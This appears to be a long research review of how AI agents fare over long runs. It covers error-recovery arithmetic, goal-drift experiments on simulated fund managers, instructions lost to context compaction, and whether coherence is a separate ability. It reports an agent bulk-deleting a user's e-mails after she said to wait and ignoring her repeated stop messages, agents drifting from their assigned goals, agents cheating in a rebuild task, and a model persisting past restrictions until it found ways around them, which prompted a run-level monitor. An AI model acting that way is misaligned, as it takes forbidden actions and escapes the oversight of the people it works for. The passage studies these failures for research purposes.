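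Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of going off track at each step and never recovers. After 2,000 steps, 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 13.5% of runs are still on track. Now suppose that an agent off track also has a 0.05 chance per step of getting back. In the long run as many agents recover at each step as go astray, so if *P* is the share on track,

0.001 × P = 0.05 × (1 − P)

and *P* = 0.05 / 0.051, or about 98%. The agent still makes about two errors in 2,000 steps, but each lasts only 20 steps on average.

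| Chance of an error per step | Chance of recovery per step | On track after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 13.5% |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 36.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 98.0% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 99.0% |

If an agent never recovers from errors, halving its error rate still leaves most runs off track. Giving it even a 1-in-200 chance of recovery per step keeps far more runs on track. Once an agent can recover, halving its error rate and doubling its chance of recovery have the same effect on the long-run share of runs that are off track. Noticing and repairing errors therefore matters most where agents currently do it badly. Rahman and colleagues found that agents do it badly when mistakes have no visible consequences.

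Some errors can't be undone, such as sending money to a fraudulent supplier. Wang and colleagues add a third state, permanent failure, to account for these errors, and find that long-run survival still depends mainly on how quickly an agent detects and repairs its errors. Suppose that in the earlier example, an agent that is off track has a 0.005 chance per step of doing something irreversible. With a recovery chance of 0.05, about 84% of runs avoid permanent failure over 2,000 steps. That falls to 40% with a recovery chance of 0.005, and to 17% with no recovery.

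The model assumes that an agent's chance of recovering stays the same however long it has been off track, which is too optimistic. The vending agents that misread a delivery date built more and more on the mistake, and a false belief is probably harder to give up after it has shaped 200 messages than after two.

### Where recovery comes from

Few studies have measured recovery so far. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and later made another. They recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first and 47.5% when it was of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery. Some types of error may also be easier to fix, so an agent that recovers from one will usually recover from another of the same type.

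*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that models don't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are worse at finding. If so, recovery could become harder even as the error rate falls.

In a small experiment, outside feedback led a model to correct an error that it otherwise carried forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process up to 400 simple records in a row and number each one. Partway through each of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the latest number in the model's history. The model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20. It could still count, but nothing in its history showed that the number was wrong. When a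 reminder of the correct count came before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20.

Coding agents get such reminders from their tests, and an automatically updated stock list could do the same for a shopkeeping agent.

### What would show ageing

The most direct evidence would be failure rates by step number, on work that is equally difficult throughout the run. The overall success rate can't show whether the risk grows. Suppose the chance of an error at each step starts at 0.001 and rises steadily to 0.002 by step 2,000. About 5% of runs would finish without an error, the same share as if the chance had stayed at 0.0015. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a model with a steadily rising error rate and reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, but its measurements cover at most 60 steps.

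Sorting ordinary runs by length doesn't show whether the risk grows either. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions with a chemistry simulator, GPT-5.1 was right about half the time when it took 5 to 11 steps, and only once in 11 attempts when it took 20 or more. The long runs were long because the agent was already failing and trying again. Designing tasks with more stages creates a different problem, because more things have to work together and even a constant risk at each stage would lower the score. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models build working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness.

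Old errors can also look like new ones. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the largest group of failures specific to long tasks were turns where the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. If agents never repair such results, the share of wrong answers rises during a run even when the rate of new mistakes is constant. The hazard at a given step should therefore be the number of runs that first go wrong there, divided by the number still running without an error when the step begins. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to study when agents end an episode early, though its episodes last only 20 steps.

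Serval's experiment comes closer to testing whether the risk of failure grows during a run. Besides numbering each record, the model had to add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Over 400 steps, it never lost count unless Serval interfered. Its errors in copying and adding stayed at about 4 per 1,000 steps, but its errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 2 to 11 per 1,000 steps after step 200.

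The later questions were harder, so this pattern may not be ageing. Some were about codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and such questions can't come near the start. For codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also reported new codes as old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second, when it had far more old codes to confuse them with. Serval can't separate the effect of time from those of a longer history and more codes to remember.

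A better test would give an agent the same small job at steps 50, 500 and 5,000, keeping the length of its history and the distance to the facts it must recall the same each time. For comparison, a new agent would do the job from the same notes and files. Semenov and Dorofeev's session of 89 unrelated tasks did part of this, and its result is some evidence that failure doesn't become more likely as a run goes on when the harness keeps the history short. For a shop or a coding project, researchers would need to score about 23,500 steps early in the runs and as many late in them to have an 80% chance of detecting that an error rate had doubled from 0.001 to 0.002.

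## Do agents drift from their goals and instructions as a run goes on?

An agent drifts when it keeps working competently but gradually starts to pursue a different goal or follow fewer rules, although nobody has told it to. A derailed agent, by contrast, stops doing useful work. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep a vending machine stocked and to ask before spending more than $200. The agent has drifted if it still runs the machine well in the third week but has started placing $500 orders without asking. It has derailed if it closes the business and writes to the FBI. Drift can be harder to notice, because sales may be as good as ever.

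An agent can stop following an instruction for at least three reasons. The instruction may become a smaller share of the context as the context grows. A 50-token rule makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-token prompt but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one. Compaction may also drop the rule or change its wording. Finally, the agent may copy its own recent actions, so that a few exceptions become a habit. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between rules that are neglected in a long context and rules that are deleted by compaction. A more attentive model could still follow a neglected rule, but not a deleted one.

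Luna failed to apply its own attendance policy, and some MerchantBench agents went from running a shop to only reacting to news from suppliers. Both cases look like drift, but neither is controlled enough to establish a cause.

### A fund manager with two possible goals

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent one goal, to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was a quarter of a year, in which the agent saw new prices and bought or sold stocks. No stock served both goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following, whatever it wrote about its intentions.

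The agent also received messages that pushed it towards the other goal, such as news of successful competitors or e-mails from worried investors, but none contained an order to change its goal. Once it had strayed, it received news articles praising the new strategy.

To measure drift, the researchers calculated φ, the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal. They compared this with the share in a run without pressure:

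drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure), or 0 if the result is negative

An agent that invests 80% of its money correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. In this test, the score can't detect drift that would happen without pressure, because the comparison run would drift too and the subtraction would cancel it out.

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Over 30 quarters, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The more capable models did not drift less; for example, with profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's only one and that it should completely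 ignore the other.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the other goal temporarily, then notice that it had met a target and switch back. Even the strongly worded instructions didn't prevent drift, which grew as the temporary phase got longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. The other models also erred more by keeping old stocks than by buying wrong new ones, and keeping old stocks could be an oversight as easily as a change of goal.

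### Distance from the instruction, or imitation?

When the temporary phase is longer, the original instruction is further back in the context and the history contains more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. Arike and colleagues edited the history to separate these two changes.

To test the effect of distance, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception (Haiku's failure to sell old stocks), drift was much lower than with the real history and barely increased as the message got longer. But a meaningless message may be easier to ignore, so real text of the same length could cause more drift.

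To test whether imitation causes drift, the researchers kept the messages that the agent had received but replaced everything it had written with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these nonsense replies, and models that had drifted more in the original test generally drifted more here too. The researchers call this suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades and so gets the highest drift score without pursuing any goal. Still, the result shows that a model's own past replies can strongly influence it. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they put wrong answers into a model's history.

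Each of the two models at the extremes then continued from the other's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's temporary phase than when it continued from its own. Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were also too small to be statistically significant, but they raised the possibility that a reliable model could pick up drift from a less reliable one.

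### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, the latest of them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They changed the measure so that it describes the fund's holdings at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

If the agent has invested its whole budget, this score is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. If an agent strays for ten quarters and then corrects its portfolio, this score returns to zero, whereas the older one would still count the earlier purchases.

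Under pressure alone, drift stayed at or very near zero for 30 quarters in every model except the old GPT-4o mini. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted, and gave a newer model the same instructions and the full history to run it for ten more quarters. They did the same with histories in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 16 or 32 quarters and then failed to switch back properly. The table shows which models consistently returned to the assigned goal.

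| | After drift under pressure | After a 16-quarter temporary goal | After a 32-quarter temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

Many of the failures were partial. After the 32-quarter phase, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agent to use its whole budget, but it might also be described as pursuing the right goal incompletely. The drifted history in the first column came from a single GPT-4o mini run, and results varied a lot between repetitions, so another history might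 have produced a different ranking.

An agent's own history can also stop it from following a new instruction. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters and left the history as it was. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. The researchers didn't mention the change in the conversation, so an agent had some reason to trust its history over its instructions.

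Inherited drift was weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first instead. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The emergency room is also a flawed test of drift, because an agent that puts a dying patient first may be objecting to its instructions rather than losing track of them.

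These results matter for long runs because a harness often passes work from one session or model to another. For example, Anthropic changed the models behind Claudius while the shop was open. A better model may not correct its predecessor's drift if it receives the predecessor's history.

### Prohibitions fade first

As the context grows, agents keep following some instructions better than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that require something in every reply, such as a status line, with rules that forbid something. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3, compliance with the prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while compliance with the requirements stayed at 100%.

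Imitation may explain the difference, because each status line gives the model another example to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing in its history to imitate. The results for another requirement, which left no visible trace in the replies, fit this explanation. Qwen followed it only 17% to 40% of the time and Nemotron 57% to 80%, though the study did not establish why. Not every model it tested showed the decline, and 25 turns is a very short run compared with running a shop or working on a coding project.

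### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, deleted e-mails belonging to Summer Yue, who, according to Fortune (2026), directs research on alignment and safety at Meta. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

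The agent began deleting old mail in bulk. A screenshot shows that Yue told it three times in about two minutes to stop, while it issued more commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but there are others. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it this inbox, so it may have just continued doing that. Yue also told a commenter that she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed them from the agent's files. And a rule lost in compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages telling it to stop. The agent afterwards said that it had violated her instruction, but a model's account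 of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what happened, especially once the user has complained.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox and the same instruction to wait. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted e-mails in 30 of them.

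The agent deleted e-mails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary still contained the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where it did not. These are not 100 independent tests, because the sessions came from 20 starting points, each continued with five different messages. The comparison still supports Yue's account.

Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may have misstated the task as well as leaving something out. In one session, the user had only asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. An agent that reads such a summary and then a reminder to wait has conflicting descriptions of its job.

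### Why summaries drop rules

Agents can lose their rules when they summarise their work. Models seem to keep what they need to continue, and an agent can usually continue without its rules. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules in a task where agents had to rebuild an existing program. The agents were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from it. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints.

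GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never lost all three. Benchmark scores don't always reflect these losses, because a program can pass its tests even if the agent broke a rule while writing it.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often tell from the files what it is building, but a request not to touch the payment system may exist only in the conversation.

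Compaction was even worse at preserving rules in broader tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who inserted instructions into long histories. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained after compaction. Many of these histories combined separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have assumed that an early instruction no longer applied. But even for 126 rules that were already part of real programming tasks, no method preserved more than 28.6%. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small, so frontier models may lose fewer rules.

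Marking a rule as important, repeating it or compacting a shorter history helped somewhat, but keeping a separate list of rules helped much more. A small model read each user message and copied any rules into the list, which the harness attached to every summary. With the list, more than 90% of the rules survived compaction. When the agent had to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list, and about 54% of the time with ordinary compaction, which is hardly better than guessing.

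### What OpenAI saw in its own long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Employees using it encountered unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

Much of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. More attempts raise the risk even if the model never changes, just as more tricks from journalists made it more likely that one would fool Claudius. Another case was a poor choice between instructions rather than drift. The model had conflicting instructions about where to share its results, and it followed the set that its user had not intended.

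OpenAI also found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs). After OpenAI trained the model for this ability, it stayed within its instructions for longer. This is the closest the account comes to describing drift, but OpenAI gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the effect was or when it began.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would never approve. When OpenAI recreated situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

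### Change over time, or a misread instruction?

A sceptic could say that most of these agents either misread their instructions from the start or gave in to pressure that would have worked just as well on the first day, so they didn't change as the run went on.

Some evidence supports this. In 2025, adding one passage to the instructions removed nearly all the drift under pressure. In the 2026 experiments, GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal after taking over a fund that had drifted. It followed the goal consistently once the instructions explicitly said that the budget included stocks it already held, but the clearer wording made little difference to most other models. In Salle and colleagues' tests, cheating began before the first compaction, so it can't have started because a summary left out the rules.

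Drift also depends on pressure and on which values an instruction conflicts with. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but held on to instructions that protected them. This difference suggests that run length alone doesn't explain the drift. Violations still tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure, perhaps because the agent kept encountering the same arguments.

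But misreading can't explain why an agent follows a rule and later breaks it. The inbox agent left every e-mail alone until compaction, and Mistral Large 3 obeyed its prohibitions more than twice as often at turn 5 as at turn 16. Misreading also can't explain why models that took over a fund drifted more after a 32-quarter temporary phase than after a 16-quarter one, since the goals were the same.

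The content of an agent's history seems to affect drift more than its length does. Tens of thousands of meaningless tokens caused little drift, and newer models withstood 30 quarters of pressure, but many of them drifted when the history contained examples of the wrong behaviour. A long run still increases the risk indirectly, because the agent has more time to accumulate bad examples and may lose a rule each time its history is compacted. The fund experiments covered little more than 100,000 tokens, which a working agent can exceed before its first compaction. Nobody seems to have measured drift in the same controlled way over a run of several days.

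## Is staying coherent over time a separate capability from completing long tasks?

Researchers and engineers explain the failures of agents on long, easy jobs in three ways. Andon Labs treats staying coherent as a separate ability. Work on error rates suggests that a long run is many steps in a row, so a model that makes few mistakes and repairs them will stay coherent. Some engineers who build long-running agents attribute coherence mostly to the harness.

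### Three explanations

On the separate-ability view, a model can be good at hard tasks and still be unable to stay coherent over a long run. Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench around this idea, and Shi and colleagues designed MerchantBench, the simulated online shop, around a refined version of it. The best argument for this view is that most tests of agents end too early to detect the problem. According to an Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer, a Vending-Bench 2 run takes 2,000 turns and a typical Terminal-Bench task takes 75, and none of the slide's benchmarks from other developers exceeds 175. An agent can do well on all of those shorter benchmarks without having to keep a promise it made 1,000 turns earlier.

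Shi and colleagues add that a long run tests coherence only if the environment keeps changing. Otherwise an agent could choose good products once and wait for the money. If coherence is a separate ability, some models should do well on hard tasks but poorly over long runs of easy work, and the same models should do poorly over long runs of any kind of work.

No single author states the whole reliability view. Sinha and colleagues calculated that small gains in accuracy per step make runs much longer. Ord described a long task as a chain of subtasks, where an agent fails because it can't recover from failing one of them. A task that takes a person 16 hours usually has many dependent steps, so an agent that loses track of them will fail it, and METR's time horizon already counts that failure. If this view is right, an agent's rates of error and recovery in short runs should be enough to calculate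 how it will do in long ones, and models should rank about the same on both.

Osmani comes closest to the harness view. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so all continuity in a run comes from text that the harness puts in the prompt. The agents that wrote the C compiler started fresh nearly 2,000 times and used tests and progress files to work out what to do next. If the harness view is right, changing the harness should matter more than changing the model, and a good harness should narrow the gaps between models.

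### Strong on one test, weak on another

Claude Fable 5's results seem to support the separate-ability view but don't establish it. Andon Labs reports that the model set a record on Blueprint-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, yet finished below Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 at every level of reasoning effort. A model can be good at spatial reasoning and bad at business for many reasons, and only some of them involve the length of the run.

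Opus 4.8 is a weaker case than it first seems. It did much worse than its predecessors on Vending-Bench 2, but Andon Labs found that it had also got worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which doesn't involve a year-long run. According to a post reproduced on the link site Backlist, one of the model's failure modes was poor robustness against hostile agents, as Anthropic's documentation suggested. An agent can fail in this way by paying a fraudulent wholesaler on day 3, which is too early for endurance to be the problem.

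Opus 4.7's results show that staying coherent is a different ability from finding things in a long text, though people often confuse the two. The newsletter thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on OpenAI's MRCR, a test of retrieval from long inputs, with 256,000 tokens of input, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. The newsletter attributes the drop to Opus 4.6's very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. But on Vending-Bench, a test of running a business for a year, Opus 4.7 earned $10,937, up from $8,018 for Opus 4.6.

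MerchantBench tests more directly whether persistence belongs to the model. Each of its eight models ran the shop in two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes, and the Sustained Window Rate measured how often the model acted in its least active month. If persistence belongs to the model, the models that keep acting in one harness should also do so in the other. To a fair extent they did, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets of rates. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most active in both harnesses and Kimi K2.6 the least. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.94.

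This is probably the best numerical evidence that staying coherent is a separate ability, but it covers only one kind of work. Nobody has shown that Kimi K2.6 also stops early when it looks after a server or a research project. Acting regularly is only part of coherence, and the highest-earning combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, was poor at acting regularly.

### Do the best models also run the best shops?

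If coherence were unrelated to other abilities, models' rankings on a business simulation would have little to do with their rankings on general tests. Two indices combine many such tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the open model GLM-5.2, describes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as a composite of nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's aggregate measure of language model capabilities.

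Only four models have both a published score on the Artificial Analysis index and a MerchantBench result. The article gives three of the index scores, and Willison quotes the fourth, for GPT-5.6 Sol, from a slightly later version of the index. The MerchantBench results are final net assets in thousands of RMB.

| | Artificial Analysis index | MerchantBench, ReAct | MerchantBench, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
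| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44 | 6.6 | 16.7 |

With the ReAct harness, the two rankings match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. With Hermes, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 swap places. These results fit the reliability view, but the comparison leaves out half the models in MerchantBench, including Qwen3.7-Max, whose results changed most between harnesses.

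Vending-Bench 2 and the ECI also have few models in common. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* puts Opus 4.7 between 156 and 159. Opus 5 scores 159 and Fable 5 scores 161.

| | ECI | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156–159 | $10,937 |
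| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | $5,478 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns except for Fable 5, which has the highest general score here and one of the more disappointing balances. But the index can't reliably separate these models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports a 90% confidence interval of 155 to 161 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which also scored 159, and the index scores in the table span only slightly more than that interval's width.

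Opus 4.7 earned twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro, although its index score was only 2 to 5 points higher. The reliability view can explain this, because small gains per step add up over thousands of steps. The separate-ability view can also explain it, if Opus 4.7 had become better at long runs. Part of the difference may be business sense, because Andon Labs says that models are getting better at staying coherent but still lack some of the analytical skills that a top score requires.

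Time horizons would be a better comparison than general indices, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, which makes it hard to rank the strongest models. Trends hint that whatever made models better in general also made them better at long tasks. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Reasoning models could explain both changes, but even then, it would be unclear whether they also made models better at running shops.

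### What changes when only the harness changes

In MerchantBench, the eight models ended with 53.3% more net assets on average in the Hermes harness than in the ReAct harness, and received 71.2% more orders. Since the models and the shop were the same, this is good evidence that the harness matters.

Much of the gain comes from Qwen3.7-Max, which earned 187.8% more in Hermes, while Opus 4.8 earned 11.5% more and Kimi K2.6 earned 4.1% less. Without Qwen3.7-Max, the average gain is about 36%. The gaps between models are larger. In ReAct, the best model ended with six times as much as the worst. The choice of model accounts for about 62% of the variation among the 16 averages, and the harness accounts for 21%. The other 17% comes from chance and from models that did unusually well or badly in a particular harness.

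These shares depend on the two harnesses the researchers compared, both of which shorten the history when it gets long. A harness that didn't would probably have done much worse, which would have made the choice of harness look more important. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, attaching a list of rules to each summary made agents far more likely to follow an earlier rule, so the harness made most of the difference for that one part of coherence.

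GPT-5.6 Sol earned 29% more in MerchantBench when it ran in Hermes, but the gain doesn't seem to come from better endurance. The model was less active there and made a third fewer tool calls. Hermes let it run code, which it used in its first decision window to price 50 products with one formula: 1.7 times the cost or the cost plus RMB 6, whichever was higher, rounded up to end in 0.9. Setting good prices at the start can raise profits all year without improving the agent's memory.

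Settings outside the harness can matter as much as the harness. Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 on Vending-Bench, but only $7,971 at a lower reasoning effort setting, "High". Opus 4.8 did better at the lower setting. Outside simulations, people usually change several things at once, as Anthropic did with Claudius, so we can't tell from better results how much the harness contributed.

### Longer runs of equally hard steps

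If staying coherent is a separate capability, longer tasks should cause some errors that the difficulty of the steps can't explain. Sinha and colleagues found such errors in their adding experiment when models didn't reason before answering. This counts against the simplest reliability view, in which the error rate stays constant. But Qwen3 models that reasoned first stayed accurate, so changing how the model worked on each step removed at least part of the problem.

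An agent using structured context eviction also did about as well on 89 unrelated tasks in one session as in separate sessions. In Serval's experiment, errors rose only where the model had to tell apart a growing number of codes. In all these tests, the harm seems to come much more from what builds up in the history, such as errors and items that resemble each other, than from the number of steps.

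That favours the reliability and harness views. However, in each of these tests, the software gives the agent its next piece of work. Agents running a shop in MerchantBench had to decide for themselves that there was something to do, and several became less active in this respect. An agent could add numbers perfectly for a thousand turns and still stop looking for new products in month three, because nobody asks it to look.

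The case for a separate ability is strongest for initiative. METR's tasks end when the work is finished, so an agent always has an unfinished job. Running a shop has no such endpoint, and an agent can always find a reason to wait until tomorrow. The evidence is still incomplete because the shops changed during the year, and an agent with a failing shop may do less because it sees fewer useful things to do.

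### An experiment to separate them

To tell the views apart, researchers would have to vary difficulty, the number of steps and elapsed time independently. Suppose the agent keeps a shop's stock records. At each step it learns of one event, such as a delivery or a sale, updates the records and decides whether to reorder. On easy steps it follows a written rule, and on hard steps it has to compare suppliers with different prices, delays and minimum orders. Runs last either 100 or 5,000 steps, and the harness either presents the steps one immediately after another or spreads them over ten days, which makes eight combinations of difficulty, number of steps and elapsed time.

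The software would know the correct records at every step, and the agent could undo any mistake. Researchers would first use short runs to measure how often an agent makes an error when it is on track, and how often it recovers when it is off track. If these rates stay constant, the share of runs on track settles at the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With a recovery rate of 0.05 per step, the share settles at 98% for easy steps with an error rate of 0.001, and at 83% for hard steps with an error rate of 0.01. It settles within the first 100 steps, so on the reliability view it should be the same at step 5,000.

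| Result at step 5,000 | View it supports |
|---|---|
| 98% on easy steps and 83% on hard ones | Reliability |
| Lower for some models in every harness, and the same models also fall short on other kinds of work | Separate ability |
| Lower for most models in one harness, but not in a better one | Harness |

A shortfall in the stock records alone wouldn't show that coherence is a separate ability, because something about that task might cause it. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different work, such as answering letters or looking after a server, and check whether the same models fall short by more than their error rates would explain. To test initiative, they could also leave out the message that announces each event, so the agent has to check for events itself.

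The experiment would take a lot of compute, because researchers would need about 135 runs at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 90%. At 5,000 steps a run, that is 675,000 steps for one model in one harness at one level of difficulty. Checking the records at many points in each run would reduce the number of runs needed.

### Ten idle days

A language model doesn't forget part of a job during a ten-day break, as a person would. Its parameters stay the same between calls, and it does no thinking while it waits. If the harness sends the same text after ten days as after ten seconds, the model chooses its reply from the same probabilities. So on all three views, spreading the experiment's steps over ten days should make no difference, as long as nothing else changes.

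In practice, goods may arrive, prices may rise, a password may expire, or the model's provider may replace it with a newer one while the agent waits. The agent's notes become less accurate each day. A longer wait also gives people more time to write to the agent, and some may want to trick it. The experiment should therefore have two idle versions, one where the shop stays frozen and one where it keeps running. If only the second causes more errors, the agent's problem is out-of-date information.

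Agents can also keep taking steps when they have no work to do. Claudius and its boss, Seymour Cash, spent some nights exchanging messages about transcendence. Each message added to the history that the next one continued, while the passing hours had no effect of their own.

For the same reason, a simulated year is a reasonable substitute for a real one. A vending agent that skips to the next morning gets the same input as one that waited all night. TechFeed reports that a Vending-Bench 2 run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. Running those messages within hours loses only what the designers didn't simulate, such as a clerk who ignores instructions or a customer with a forged company charter.

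### Weeks of work in fourteen hours

Much of the work that takes people weeks doesn't require an agent to run for weeks. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly in 14 hours. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would make Opus 4.7 about 6 to 49 times as fast.

| Human time | Agent's time at 6 times the speed | Agent's time at 49 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
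| 16 hours | 2.8 hours | 20 minutes |
| One month (160 hours) | 28 hours | 3.3 hours |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 15 days | 41 hours |

At these speeds, a model could reach a time horizon of a month without having to run for much more than a day. If the work can be split among several agents running at once, each could run for even less time.

The range is only a rough guide, because the human time is an estimate and gotree is a success that Epoch AI chose to highlight, on a task with exact tests. An attempt at a larger program took 19 days and failed. Other work may also involve waiting that no model can shorten. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, including 20 spent waiting for test results or replies. An agent that does the other 80 hours of work 49 times as fast still needs about 21.6 hours in total, making it less than five times as fast overall.

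### Work that can't be hurried

Some jobs are standing operations, in which outside events determine how long the work lasts. A faster agent spends more of the time waiting but doesn't finish sooner. Running a shop for a year takes a year, because the shop has to be open when customers come. Watching a power station for faults is similar, as is keeping a program running unnoticed on someone else's computers.

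Not every standing operation is demanding. An agent that works in half-hour cycles, like Mona at the café in Stockholm, goes through 17,520 of them in a year. If its only job were to switch on a heater below 18°C, it would need no memory, and a thermostat could do the job better. The simple program in MerchantBench also kept its shop open every day of the year.

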